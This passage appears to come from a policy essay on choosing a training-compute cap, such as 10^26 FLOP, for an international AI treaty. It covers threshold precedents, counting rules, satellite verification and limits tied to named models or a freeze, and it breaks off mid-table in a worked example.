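Taking the midpoint of two exponents doesn't always produce a power of ten. For 10^25 and 10^26, it gives 10^25.5, or about 3.2 × 10^25, which is not a round number. The arithmetic midpoint, 5.5 × 10^25, is at least close to 5 × 10^25. A state that hopes to finish at 10^26 and faces an offer of 10^25 might therefore open at 10^27, so that the midpoint of the exponents is 26.

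Even specialists can confuse one kind of average with another. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends estimating a model's training compute in two ways and taking the geometric mean, but its annex specifies the harmonic mean. The two kinds of estimate differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and with a gap that small, the choice of mean changes the result by less than 2 per cent. For offers of 10^25 and 10^27, however, the harmonic mean is about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the geometric mean of 10^26.

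### What counts towards the total

Two states could agree on a limit of 10^26, written the same way in both languages, and still disagree about which models it allows. The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training", but it is not obvious what that includes. Erben and colleagues suggest counting any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters and any that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. They would exclude most other computation, including discarded experiments.

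A developer with ten models that each used 10^25 FLOP in training can join them into a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its component networks for each input. Adding up the training compute gives 10^26 FLOP, but Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, which gives 10^25. If the developer instead merges the ten models' parameters into a single set, Erben and colleagues recommend adding up the models' separate training compute, which gives 10^26 if they didn't start from a shared base.

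Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but they see no evidence that this would become common. Their view is reasonable for a reporting threshold, where hiding compute saves paperwork. Under a cap, hiding compute would give the developer a more capable model than the treaty was meant to allow, and the developer could join any number of models each just below the limit.

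Post-training, which follows a model's main training run, can also raise the total. It took about 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Erben and colleagues would count it, but some forms of training involve much more computation than the updates to the model themselves. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count both. A rule that counted only the learning would make the total about 540 times smaller, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same proportions would count as less than 2 × 10^23.

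Synthetic data, or training material generated by other models, is more contentious. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate it, because developers can reuse the data for other models and an auditor would struggle to work out which model produced it. They concede that recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model's capabilities and so should count.

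Number formats make it unclear what counts as one operation. Halving the number of bits in each number typically lets the same chips perform twice as many operations per second. Erben and colleagues would count every operation equally whatever the format, because models trained with the same number of operations end up with similar capabilities. But they also suggest that the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token could fall to 0.16 for experimental models that replace most multiplications with much simpler one-bit operations. They base that figure on energy savings, which in effect changes the unit from operations to energy. On that basis, a run that would normally count as 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP would fit under a cap of 10^26.

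Smaller allowances also matter more under a cap. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave minor techniques out of the count if together they use less than 20 per cent of the total compute, partly because current thresholds are a factor of ten apart. If a cap used the same rule, a state could train with up to a quarter more compute than the stated limit.

### What the parties have to define first

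For 10^26 to work as a limit, the parties must agree to count total operations rather than speed, spending or energy, and decide whether low-precision operations count in full. They also need rules for post-training, synthetic data, discarded runs and models built from other models, and for which estimate to use when two methods give different results. Writing the limit as an exponent or in words doesn't change what it permits, but it may affect whether the parties think of that number.

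Even if negotiators settle these definitions first, they can't count on adjusting the cap to fit them when both sides already expect the talks to end at 10^26. For example, if a new counting rule doubled every model's total, the cap would have to rise to 2 × 10^26 to allow the same training as 10^26 did before. A state that wants a higher cap could instead accept 10^26 and press for looser counting rules. In the case of the ten models, a single rule has the same effect as raising the cap to the next power of ten.

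## How 10^26 entered law, and which power of ten to choose

The precedent for 10^26 comes from the United States and South Korea, where legislators and officials have used it since 2023, but only as a reporting threshold. The European Union chose 10^25, and most draft compute treaties use powers of ten other than these two.

### Why American officials chose 10^26

*Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) introduced the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government when they were training such a model and share the results of their safety tests.

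Officials partly explained the figure at briefings before the order came out. One said the threshold would not cover any system then on the market and was meant for the next generation of models, CIO Dive reported. According to MeriTalk, an official also said it would not cover systems "trained by graduate students or even professors". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, attended a briefing and gives much the same account in Henshall's *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023).

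This explains roughly where officials wanted the threshold, but not why they chose 10^26. The most capable public model was OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimates put its training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would have exempted it too. Henshall cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch that training compute was doubling every six months. At that rate, developers would pass 5 × 10^25 about eight months after GPT-4 and 10^26 after about fourteen, so either threshold would have covered the next generation of models. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called 10^26 an arbitrary threshold. That seems fair for the choice of 10^26 over 5 × 10^25, but officials did have a reason to want a number somewhat above GPT-4's training compute.

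California state senator Scott Wiener gave a similar reason for using 10^26 in his AI safety bill, SB 1047. According to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, he wrote that the figure was "a clear way to exclude" many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. To be covered by the bill, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, which is close to Clark's estimate for a run of 10^26 operations.

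SB 1047 also contained a compute threshold that was not a power of ten. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further for some purpose, would have created a new covered model if it took more than 3 × 10^25 operations. That figure is about halfway between 10^25 and 10^26 on a logarithmic scale, so lawmakers can evidently choose a value between powers of ten when they want one.

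### Why the EU chose 10^25

European negotiators were slower to settle on compute. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023) reports that in autumn 2023 they were discussing several ways to identify the most powerful models, including model size, amount of data, computing resources and benchmark scores. Talks broke down on 10 November when larger member states tried to withdraw the whole approach. A later note from the Council of the EU (2023) describes a compromise with two numerical thresholds, one for training compute and one for the number of business users.

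A compromise text from early December 2023 already contained 10^25, the same figure as the final AI Act. It is unclear whether an earlier draft had 10^26, so there is no good evidence that the Europeans started from the American number and lowered it.

The lower figure covered existing models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) still thought it was too high, because the only models he knew of above it were GPT-4, potentially Gemini, and perhaps one or two others.

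The US and the EU both chose powers of ten, but different ones, because they wanted to regulate different models. GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between 10^25 and 10^26. American officials wanted to exempt existing models, so they chose 10^26. The EU chose 10^25, which brought GPT-4 under its rules.

### How 10^26 spread

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but legislators had already begun to copy its compute threshold. The table lists the main thresholds that governments have adopted or nearly adopted.

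| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Notify the government, share safety-test results | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million | Safety testing and precautions | The governor vetoed it in 2024 |
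| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Report critical safety incidents, including theft of a model | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Report safety incidents within about 72 hours | Law |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26, with two further criteria | Identify, assess and reduce risks | In force since January 2026 |

South Korea's duties also depend on whether a system uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Korean government is generally deferring fines for at least the first year.

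In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described 10^26 as having "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". The threshold was less established in US federal policy. The Biden administration had also used 10^26 in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025), but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind them.

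Congress might restore the 10^26 threshold. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva security policy institute GCSP, describes the draft's compute threshold as "comparable" to South Korea's but gives no figure. Also in June, Trump signed an executive order on AI that asks for voluntary testing and rejects mandatory licensing. For now, the American precedent for 10^26 is mainly state laws.

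People who repeat the number often get its unit wrong. CIO Dive, ABC News and a translated South Korean press release all give the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100 billion H100 chips, while *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The exponent has apparently become better known than the quantity it describes. That may help two delegations think of the same number, but they would still have to agree on what it measures.

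### Whether China uses a similar number

GCSP also reports that a framework from TC260, the Chinese committee that sets national cybersecurity standards, has a separate tier for advanced systems "near the same marker" as South Korea's 10^26. If so, roughly the same figure appears in both American and Chinese rules, and officials from each country could expect the other side to know it.

The claim is unconfirmed. GCSP does not quote the Chinese framework or say which clause contains the figure. ABC News reported in 2024 that China's government had looked at measuring computing power to decide which systems need safeguards, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions discussions in Chinese policy circles. Neither gives a number, so they don't show that China prefers 10^26.

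Without a Chinese threshold, 10^26 could still be a focal point, because Chinese specialists surely know the American figure and American specialists surely know that they do. But a number that appears only in the laws of the United States and one of its allies could look to Beijing like an American demand. A Chinese delegation might then resist it or ask for something in return for accepting it.

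GCSP cites the TC260 framework as evidence of a growing consensus, which it says supports a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank. The group's July 2026 report, *The Essential Convergence*, suggests that governments give extra scrutiny to systems that are trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and show capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The group wants governments to review this range as algorithms improve.

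A band from 10^26 to 10^27 is easier to agree on than a single figure, but negotiators would still have to decide where duties begin. If they turned the band into a cap, a state that wanted a low limit could cite 10^26 and its rival could cite 10^27, both from the same report. In a range this narrow, negotiators would also consider numbers such as 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26.

### The caps in draft agreements

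Some researchers have proposed outright caps. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and the means of verifying them, and found that four specify compute limits. The strictest is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), meant to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. The other three are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

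| Proposal | Cap (FLOP) | Monitoring or licensing starts at (FLOP) | Cap on speed (FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Not given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Not given | Not given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

Every number in the table is a power of ten, but the highest cap is 1,000 times the lowest. As in Schelling's money game, the preference for round numbers narrows the options to powers of ten but doesn't determine which one to choose.

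None of the four proposals uses 10^26, either as a cap or as the level where monitoring starts, although all of them date from 2025, when the number was already familiar from American policy. But their authors were trying to design good rules and did not need a rival's agreement. Two governments in the final week of a negotiation might care more about choosing a number the other side will recognise.

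Miotti and colleagues propose the same cap as Aguirre but a lower speed limit. At Aguirre's speed limit, a cluster would take about 116 days to perform 10^27 operations. At the limit set by Miotti and colleagues, it would take more than three years, and in 116 days it would reach only 10^26. For any single cluster on a normal schedule, the speed limit would matter more than the cap.

### How to choose the exponent

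One way to choose a limit is by whether it falls above, at or below the level of the most capable existing models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed 10^26 above this frontier, 10^25 at it and 10^24 below it. A limit above the frontier covers models whose new capabilities are hard to predict. A limit at the frontier covers models that may already be dangerous. A limit below it is the most cautious but may burden developers unnecessarily.

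These labels went out of date quickly. Developers have since released models above 10^26, so a government that still wanted a limit above the frontier would have to choose a higher exponent. Two governments that both wanted such a limit could still choose different numbers if they disagreed about how much compute the largest model had used.

Another approach is to estimate how much compute would be dangerous and set the limit below that. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the cap of 10^24 this way, although it starts by saying that nobody knows the dangerous level. Researchers can predict how a model's errors in predicting text will fall as training compute rises, but not how low the errors must fall before the model can, for example, do AI research by itself. These predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay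 the same, but both have been improving.

MIRI then argues that existing models may be close to some dangerous capabilities. AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard. It therefore wants a cap well below the frontier, even though it does not think the frontier models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense.

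MIRI also expects a treaty to take one or two years to take effect, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI was writing, so a two-year delay alone justifies lowering the cap by nearly one power of ten.

MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is low enough that developers could not train some existing models again. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the cap costs around a million dollars. People could keep using larger models that already existed, and developers could give them up to 10^23 FLOP of further training.

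MIRI's reasons all support a low cap, but none supports 10^24 over 2 × 10^24 or 5 × 10^23. MIRI calls its figures a best guess and expects negotiators to revise them. It also accepts that a cap can be too low, because the world would lose the benefits of safe, more capable models. How low to set the cap depends on how a government weighs those benefits against an unknown danger, and the two sides of a negotiation would disagree about that. Someone could accept MIRI's whole argument, including the fog analogy, and still propose 10^26 because they think the cliff is probably far away.

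A government with a firm estimate of the dangerous level would still need a safety margin. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. If a government thought that models became dangerous at 10^27, a margin of that size would give a cap between about 3 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The only power of ten in that range is 10^26. Roundness can help in this way only if negotiators already agree about where the danger starts. Analysis then narrows the options to a factor of about six, and choosing the round number in that range saves them from arguing about the rest.

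### Why verification favours higher caps

Large training runs are easier to detect than small ones, so both sides have a reason to prefer a higher cap. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, each performing about 10^15 operations per second, takes about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can find most sites above that level, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

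Data centres can be identified in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s usually has large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of that size. Smaller sites use ordinary equipment. The table shows how many H100s a state would need to reach each proposed cap in 116 days, with descriptions from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 116 days | Power | What a satellite might see |
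| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling |
| 10^25 | 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10^26 | 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants |
| 10^27 | 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to hide |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt line comes from one open study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, but there were only four smaller sites. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the study did not test attempts to hide a data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

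Electricity records have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough that inspectors could plausibly check each one. For sites above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings use a comparable amount of power.

The match between 10^26 and the satellite limit is partly luck. It holds only for a run of about four months on H100s. A state willing to wait a little over three years could reach 10^26 with 1,000 H100s, at a site that satellites might well miss. If newer chips perform twice as many operations for the same electricity, a 10-megawatt site would reach 2 × 10^26 in the same 116 days. The smallest run that satellites can detect will therefore keep growing, and it won't stay close to a power of ten.

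A low cap would be easier to enforce if inspectors did not have to search for sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a treaty could track new chips from the factory, because few companies make them, and monitor each chip in a declared data centre. Neither method depends much on the level of the cap. Chips that owners already have and might not declare are harder to track. About 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave perhaps a million unaccounted for.

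MIRI accepts that violations of a higher cap would be easier to detect, since 100,000 chips and a run of 10^26 are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips and a run of 10^24, but it gives this consideration little weight. Its draft would require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s, though MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not do this reliably. It argues that an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would still need two years to reach 10^24, and that someone might notice it in that time.

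I think rival governments would give detection more weight than MIRI does. Each would worry about obeying a low cap while its rival secretly broke it. A cap of 10^24 that a rival could break with a container of chips might leave an honest state worse off than a cap of 10^26 that satellites could help to enforce. Easier detection is a better argument for 10^26 than its roundness, though it would also support 10^27.

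### Whether a reporting threshold could become a cap

South Korea's decree is the closest thing to a compute-related test of Schelling's claim that negotiators reuse terms from irrelevant earlier negotiations. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials explained that they chose 10^26 in light of advances in technology and foreign regulation, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard".

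They wrote this in November 2025, ten months after Trump revoked the order that introduced the standard. The number was still in use after losing its original legal force, much as Schelling would have expected. But this is not clean evidence that it lasted without legal backing, because California had by then adopted 10^26 in SB 53, which the ministry also mentioned.

The ministry also listed the EU's 10^25, and precedent seems to have narrowed its choice to 10^25 and 10^26. It said it wanted to promote the AI industry and keep regulation to the minimum necessary, which favoured the higher threshold because it burdens fewer companies. Rival states with opposed aims could narrow the choice to the same two numbers and then fail to agree on one.

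South Korea also borrowed a reporting threshold and used it as one. Turning a reporting threshold into a cap is a bigger step, because regulators set reporting thresholds where they want to start paying attention, which should be well below where they want training to stop. If a treaty set the cap at 10^26, no developer could lawfully train a model large enough to fall under California's law.

All three draft agreements that give both a cap and a lower monitored level set the cap at exactly 100 times that level. If negotiators kept 10^26 as the reporting threshold and followed this pattern, the cap would be 10^28. Starting from the EU's 10^25, it would be 10^27, which is the cap that Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues propose. A treaty might therefore use the precedent as the level where monitoring starts, rather than as the cap.

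The existing thresholds are also provisional. Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce change the figure, and the European Commission can amend the EU's. At a press briefing on the AI Act, the Commission called 10^25 an "initial threshold", according to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. A cap needs to be more permanent than this. When regulators are supposed to raise a threshold, the next power of ten is an obvious answer to Schelling's question "If not here, where?"

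In practice, regulators have been slow to change their compute thresholds. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update 10^25, but that by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. A provisional number can last a long time if nobody can agree on a replacement. This inertia might help a cap of 10^26 survive once it was in a treaty, but it isn't a reason for the parties to choose 10^26.

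Opponents would also fight harder against a cap. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to the threshold in California's SB 1047 by asking, "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" This was a weak argument against the bill, since a developer could have trained such a model after taking safety precautions, but it is a serious objection to a cap, because nobody could train the model at all. Governments that had accepted 10^26 as a trigger for paperwork would have to defend it again as a limit on training.

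The largest obstacle is that developers have already passed both 10^25 and 10^26. By April 2025 there were 2 publicly available models above 10^26 and about 30 above 10^25, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25. Interpolating at a constant percentage growth rate gives a rough estimate of 11 and 65 models, respectively, for December 2026. The forecast is uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 45 to 148 for models above 10^26 in 2028.

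American officials chose 10^26 in 2023 because no existing model had used that much training compute. A cap at 10^26 today would stop companies from repeating some training runs they have already completed. Following the officials' reasoning would now mean choosing a higher power of ten.

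## Limits tied to the present: a named model or a freeze

Negotiators could avoid choosing between powers of ten by tying the limit to a named model or to a freeze on a stated date. Enforcers would then have to work out how much compute the named model took, or how much frontier models had used by that date. Most leading companies do not publish these figures.

### The case for naming a model

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier without disclosing how much compute it took to train. Even so, readers who had never heard of a floating-point operation knew which system the letter meant, and many had tried it.

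A minister cannot tell from "10^26 operations" what the permitted models can do. If the limit is a model she has used, she knows roughly what she is agreeing to. Experience with the model is also some evidence of safety. In MIRI's analogy of the foggy cliff, a model that the public has used for a year without disaster is ground that someone has already driven over. A power of ten does not provide that reassurance. Even when the limit is a named model, however, better training methods could make a new model of the same size more dangerous than the original.

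A limit that names a model is also easy to repeat accurately. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, a forum post, argues that large groups can coordinate only on policies that fit into a few words and leave nothing to fill in, such as "Shut it all down". According to the post, a compute limit does not qualify because anyone can ask why the figure is not higher or lower, at least until one figure is famous enough to be a "Schelling number". This test is rather strict, since Schelling's respondents often converged on numbers, but it helps explain why draft treaties contain caps from 10^24 to 10^27. "Nothing bigger than GPT-4" leaves much less room for such variation.

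Setting the limit at "GPT-4" still leaves some ambiguity, because the name covers a family of models. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the original GPT-4, 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o, so the limit could nearly double depending on which model the parties meant.

"More powerful" is ambiguous too, because the model with the most training compute is not always the most capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. If a treaty set Grok 4 as the limit and measured compute, developers with better methods could build a considerably more capable model without violating the treaty. If the treaty measured capability instead, nobody could tell whether a training run was legal until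 it ended.

The campaign group PauseAI dealt with the ambiguity by defining "more powerful than GPT-4". Its definition includes any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, about half the compute thought to have been used to train GPT-4. PauseAI started from a named model but used a power of ten when it needed a rule.

Rival states would also have difficulty verifying a limit tied to a named model. The largest known training runs are American, so the reference model would probably be American too, and only its developer would know how much compute was used to train it. China would have to trust a company in the rival country about the size of the limit it was accepting.

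### The case for a freeze

Schelling tested the pull of the status quo with a game in which one player has a sheet of paper with an X on it and the other has a blank sheet. Without communicating, the first player can leave or erase the X, and the second can leave the sheet blank or write an X. If exactly one sheet ends up with an X, its holder gets $3 and the other player gets $2. Otherwise neither gets anything.

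The players succeed if they both leave their sheets alone or both change them. Schelling found that 18 of the 22 people with an X left it, and 14 of the 19 people with a blank sheet left it blank. If one player were drawn at random from each group, both would have left their sheets alone about 60 per cent of the time, and both would have changed them only about 5 per cent of the time. Most people with the blank sheet accepted the smaller prize, although they would have received the larger one if both players had changed their sheets. Schelling's explanation was that the status quo is apparently "more obvious than change".

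A freeze at today's level would be a drastic change of course, whereas keeping the status quo in the game meant doing nothing. If governments do nothing about AI, compute will keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent range: fourfold to sixfold). So although a freeze looks like the same solution, and like the X favours whoever is already ahead, the game gives no reason to expect rivals to choose it over carrying on.

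Schelling's game is better evidence about where governments would stop, if they had already decided to, than about whether they would stop. The current position is a ready answer to Schelling's question "If not here, where?", and people who had to match a partner's choice of year mostly wrote the current one. But both players in Schelling's game could see where the X was, whereas two governments considering a freeze would each know, at best, their own position and have to guess the other's.

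### What "today" would mean

Recent calls to stop mostly don't define the present level. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. It names no model, date or amount of compute. MIRI's draft treaty sets a cap of 10^24, but this is far below today's frontier and would reverse several years of growth. A commenter on *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* suggests an "AI summer", in which developers pause fundamental research and people enjoy the systems they already have. This resembles a freeze, but it would need a rule for distinguishing fundamental research from other work.

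Diplomats drafting a freeze would have to choose a date. If they announce it in advance, every developer has a reason to finish a bigger run first. Even without a rush, fivefold annual growth adds about 14 per cent a month, so six months of talks would more than double the level at which the freeze took effect. A date in the past removes the incentive to hurry, but it makes any larger model trained since then a violation, or at least an exception they would have to negotiate.

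Negotiators would also have to decide which models set the level. Companies finish training models before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Epoch AI's list of large models from 2025 included Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training, with a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A government with a huge run half finished on the chosen date would want to count the whole run, while its rival would want to count only the compute used by then, or none of it.

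Under the US export rule of January 2025, approved data-centre operators could fine-tune a controlled model as long as this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used to train it, according to the copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the allowance is 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than a cap of 10^26 would allow for a whole new model.

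### Why an anchor is not yet a focal point

The size of a famous model is likely to anchor any negotiator who knows it. In *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler had students negotiate the sale of a business and found that whichever side made the first offer, buyer or seller, tended to get the better price. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on information that weighed against the offer, such as the opponent's alternatives or its own target.

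Precise numbers seem to anchor more strongly than round ones. In *Precise offers are potent anchors*, Mason, Lee and colleagues first asked people to imagine haggling over jewellery. People who received a $20 offer countered an average of $9.54 away from it, compared with $8.17 for those who received an offer of $19 or $21. In a later experiment, pairs bargained face to face over a car, and the researchers told about half of the buyers who made the first offer to use a precise figure. Sellers asked for $4,235 more than a round offer but only $3,197 more than a precise one. The researchers also found that people thought those who made precise offers were better informed.

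On this evidence, a delegation that proposed a cap at Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, might meet less resistance than one that proposed 5 × 10^26. It is less clear that the delegation would get a better treaty. The average final price of the car was $12,932 after a precise offer and $13,022 after a round one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Buyers who made precise offers had tended to open higher, so their sellers had less far to come down.

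However, two delegations can have different anchors. If the American delegation's briefing gives the largest run as 5 × 10^26 and the Chinese delegation's gives it as 1.3 × 10^27, each side will make offers near its own figure, which will move the offers further apart.

An anchor can turn into a focal point if both sides have seen it and each knows the other has. In another of Schelling's games, two players had to pick the same one of five letters, without knowing each other's prizes. One player proposed R, and then the organiser cut off communication. Five of the eight proposers and eight of the nine recipients chose R, because they had no other letter to coordinate on. In treaty talks, both sides can keep talking, so the other side can reply with its own figure and there are soon two candidate figures. A model's training compute would have a better chance of becoming a focal point if it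 were public knowledge in both countries before the talks began.

### How large the biggest training runs are

It is not public knowledge in either country. In 2025 Epoch AI identified 33 models that had probably taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. It rated its estimates as high-precision for only 9 and gave no figure for 8, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had a high-precision estimate. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) likewise describes the exact figures for most frontier models as often proprietary.

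When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI often estimates its compute from test scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that would explain the new model's scores. Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out known models one at a time and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model that took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24.

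| Model | Country | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | US | 2.1 × 10^25 | Training hardware and duration |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 3.4 × 10^25 (range 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26) | Company comments about cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | US | 1.5 × 10^26 (range 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) | Comparison with other models |
| Grok 3 | US | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, training time and company statements |
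| Grok 4 | US | About 5 × 10^26 | Largest run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026 |
| Largest models of 2026 | US | 1.3 × 10^27 | Nesov's inference from hardware |
| Doubao-pro | China | 2.5 × 10^25 | Parameters and training data |
| GLM-4-Plus | China | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |

The 1.3 × 10^27 figure comes from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), an independent analysis of what the available chips could train and serve. Nesov thinks the model is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. If frontier compute had followed its long-run trend of fivefold growth a year from Grok 4's level in July 2025, the largest run by December 2026 would be about 5 × 10^27. That may be too high, because Grok 4 was unusually large for its time. Still, reasonable guesses about the largest American training run now differ by a factor of ten, from the largest that Epoch AI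 has been able to identify to the 5 × 10^27 implied by the trend.

Even less evidence is available for China. The Chinese estimates in the table are from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer claims are hard to convert into a compute total. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses whether DeepSeek trained its latest model on Huawei chips, and whether the delivery company Meituan trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Even if Meituan did, the compute can't be calculated from the parameter count without knowing the amount of training data.

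A data centre's capacity gives a rough upper bound on the size of a run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, based on satellite images and company disclosures. If 10,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 116 days, the whole site could perform about 8 × 10^26 in that time. A real run would probably fall well short. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, note that large clusters of Huawei chips have historically achieved poor utilisation, and that the runs Huawei had disclosed used only several thousand chips.

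According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the Inner Mongolia site has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could perform more than 10^28 operations in 116 days. This shows that America is ahead in hardware, but not how much larger its largest training run is than China's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) doesn't settle this either, because it covers the total computing power that five American developers use, which they divide between training, experiments and serving customers.

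A limit tied to a model is subject to all of this uncertainty. If the parties set a cap of "no more than the largest model of 2026", one side could read it as 5 × 10^26 and the other as 5 × 10^27, and both could cite a respectable source.

### A worked example

Suppose the parties somehow learn that Side A's largest run took 6 × 10^26 FLOP and Side B's took 8 × 10^25, so A is ahead by a factor of 7.5. The table compares four agreements they might reach.

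| Agreement | A's limit (FLOP) | B's limit (FLOP) | Change for A | Change for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each side freezes at its own level | 6 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | None | None |
| Common ceiling at A's level | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | None | May grow 7.5 times |
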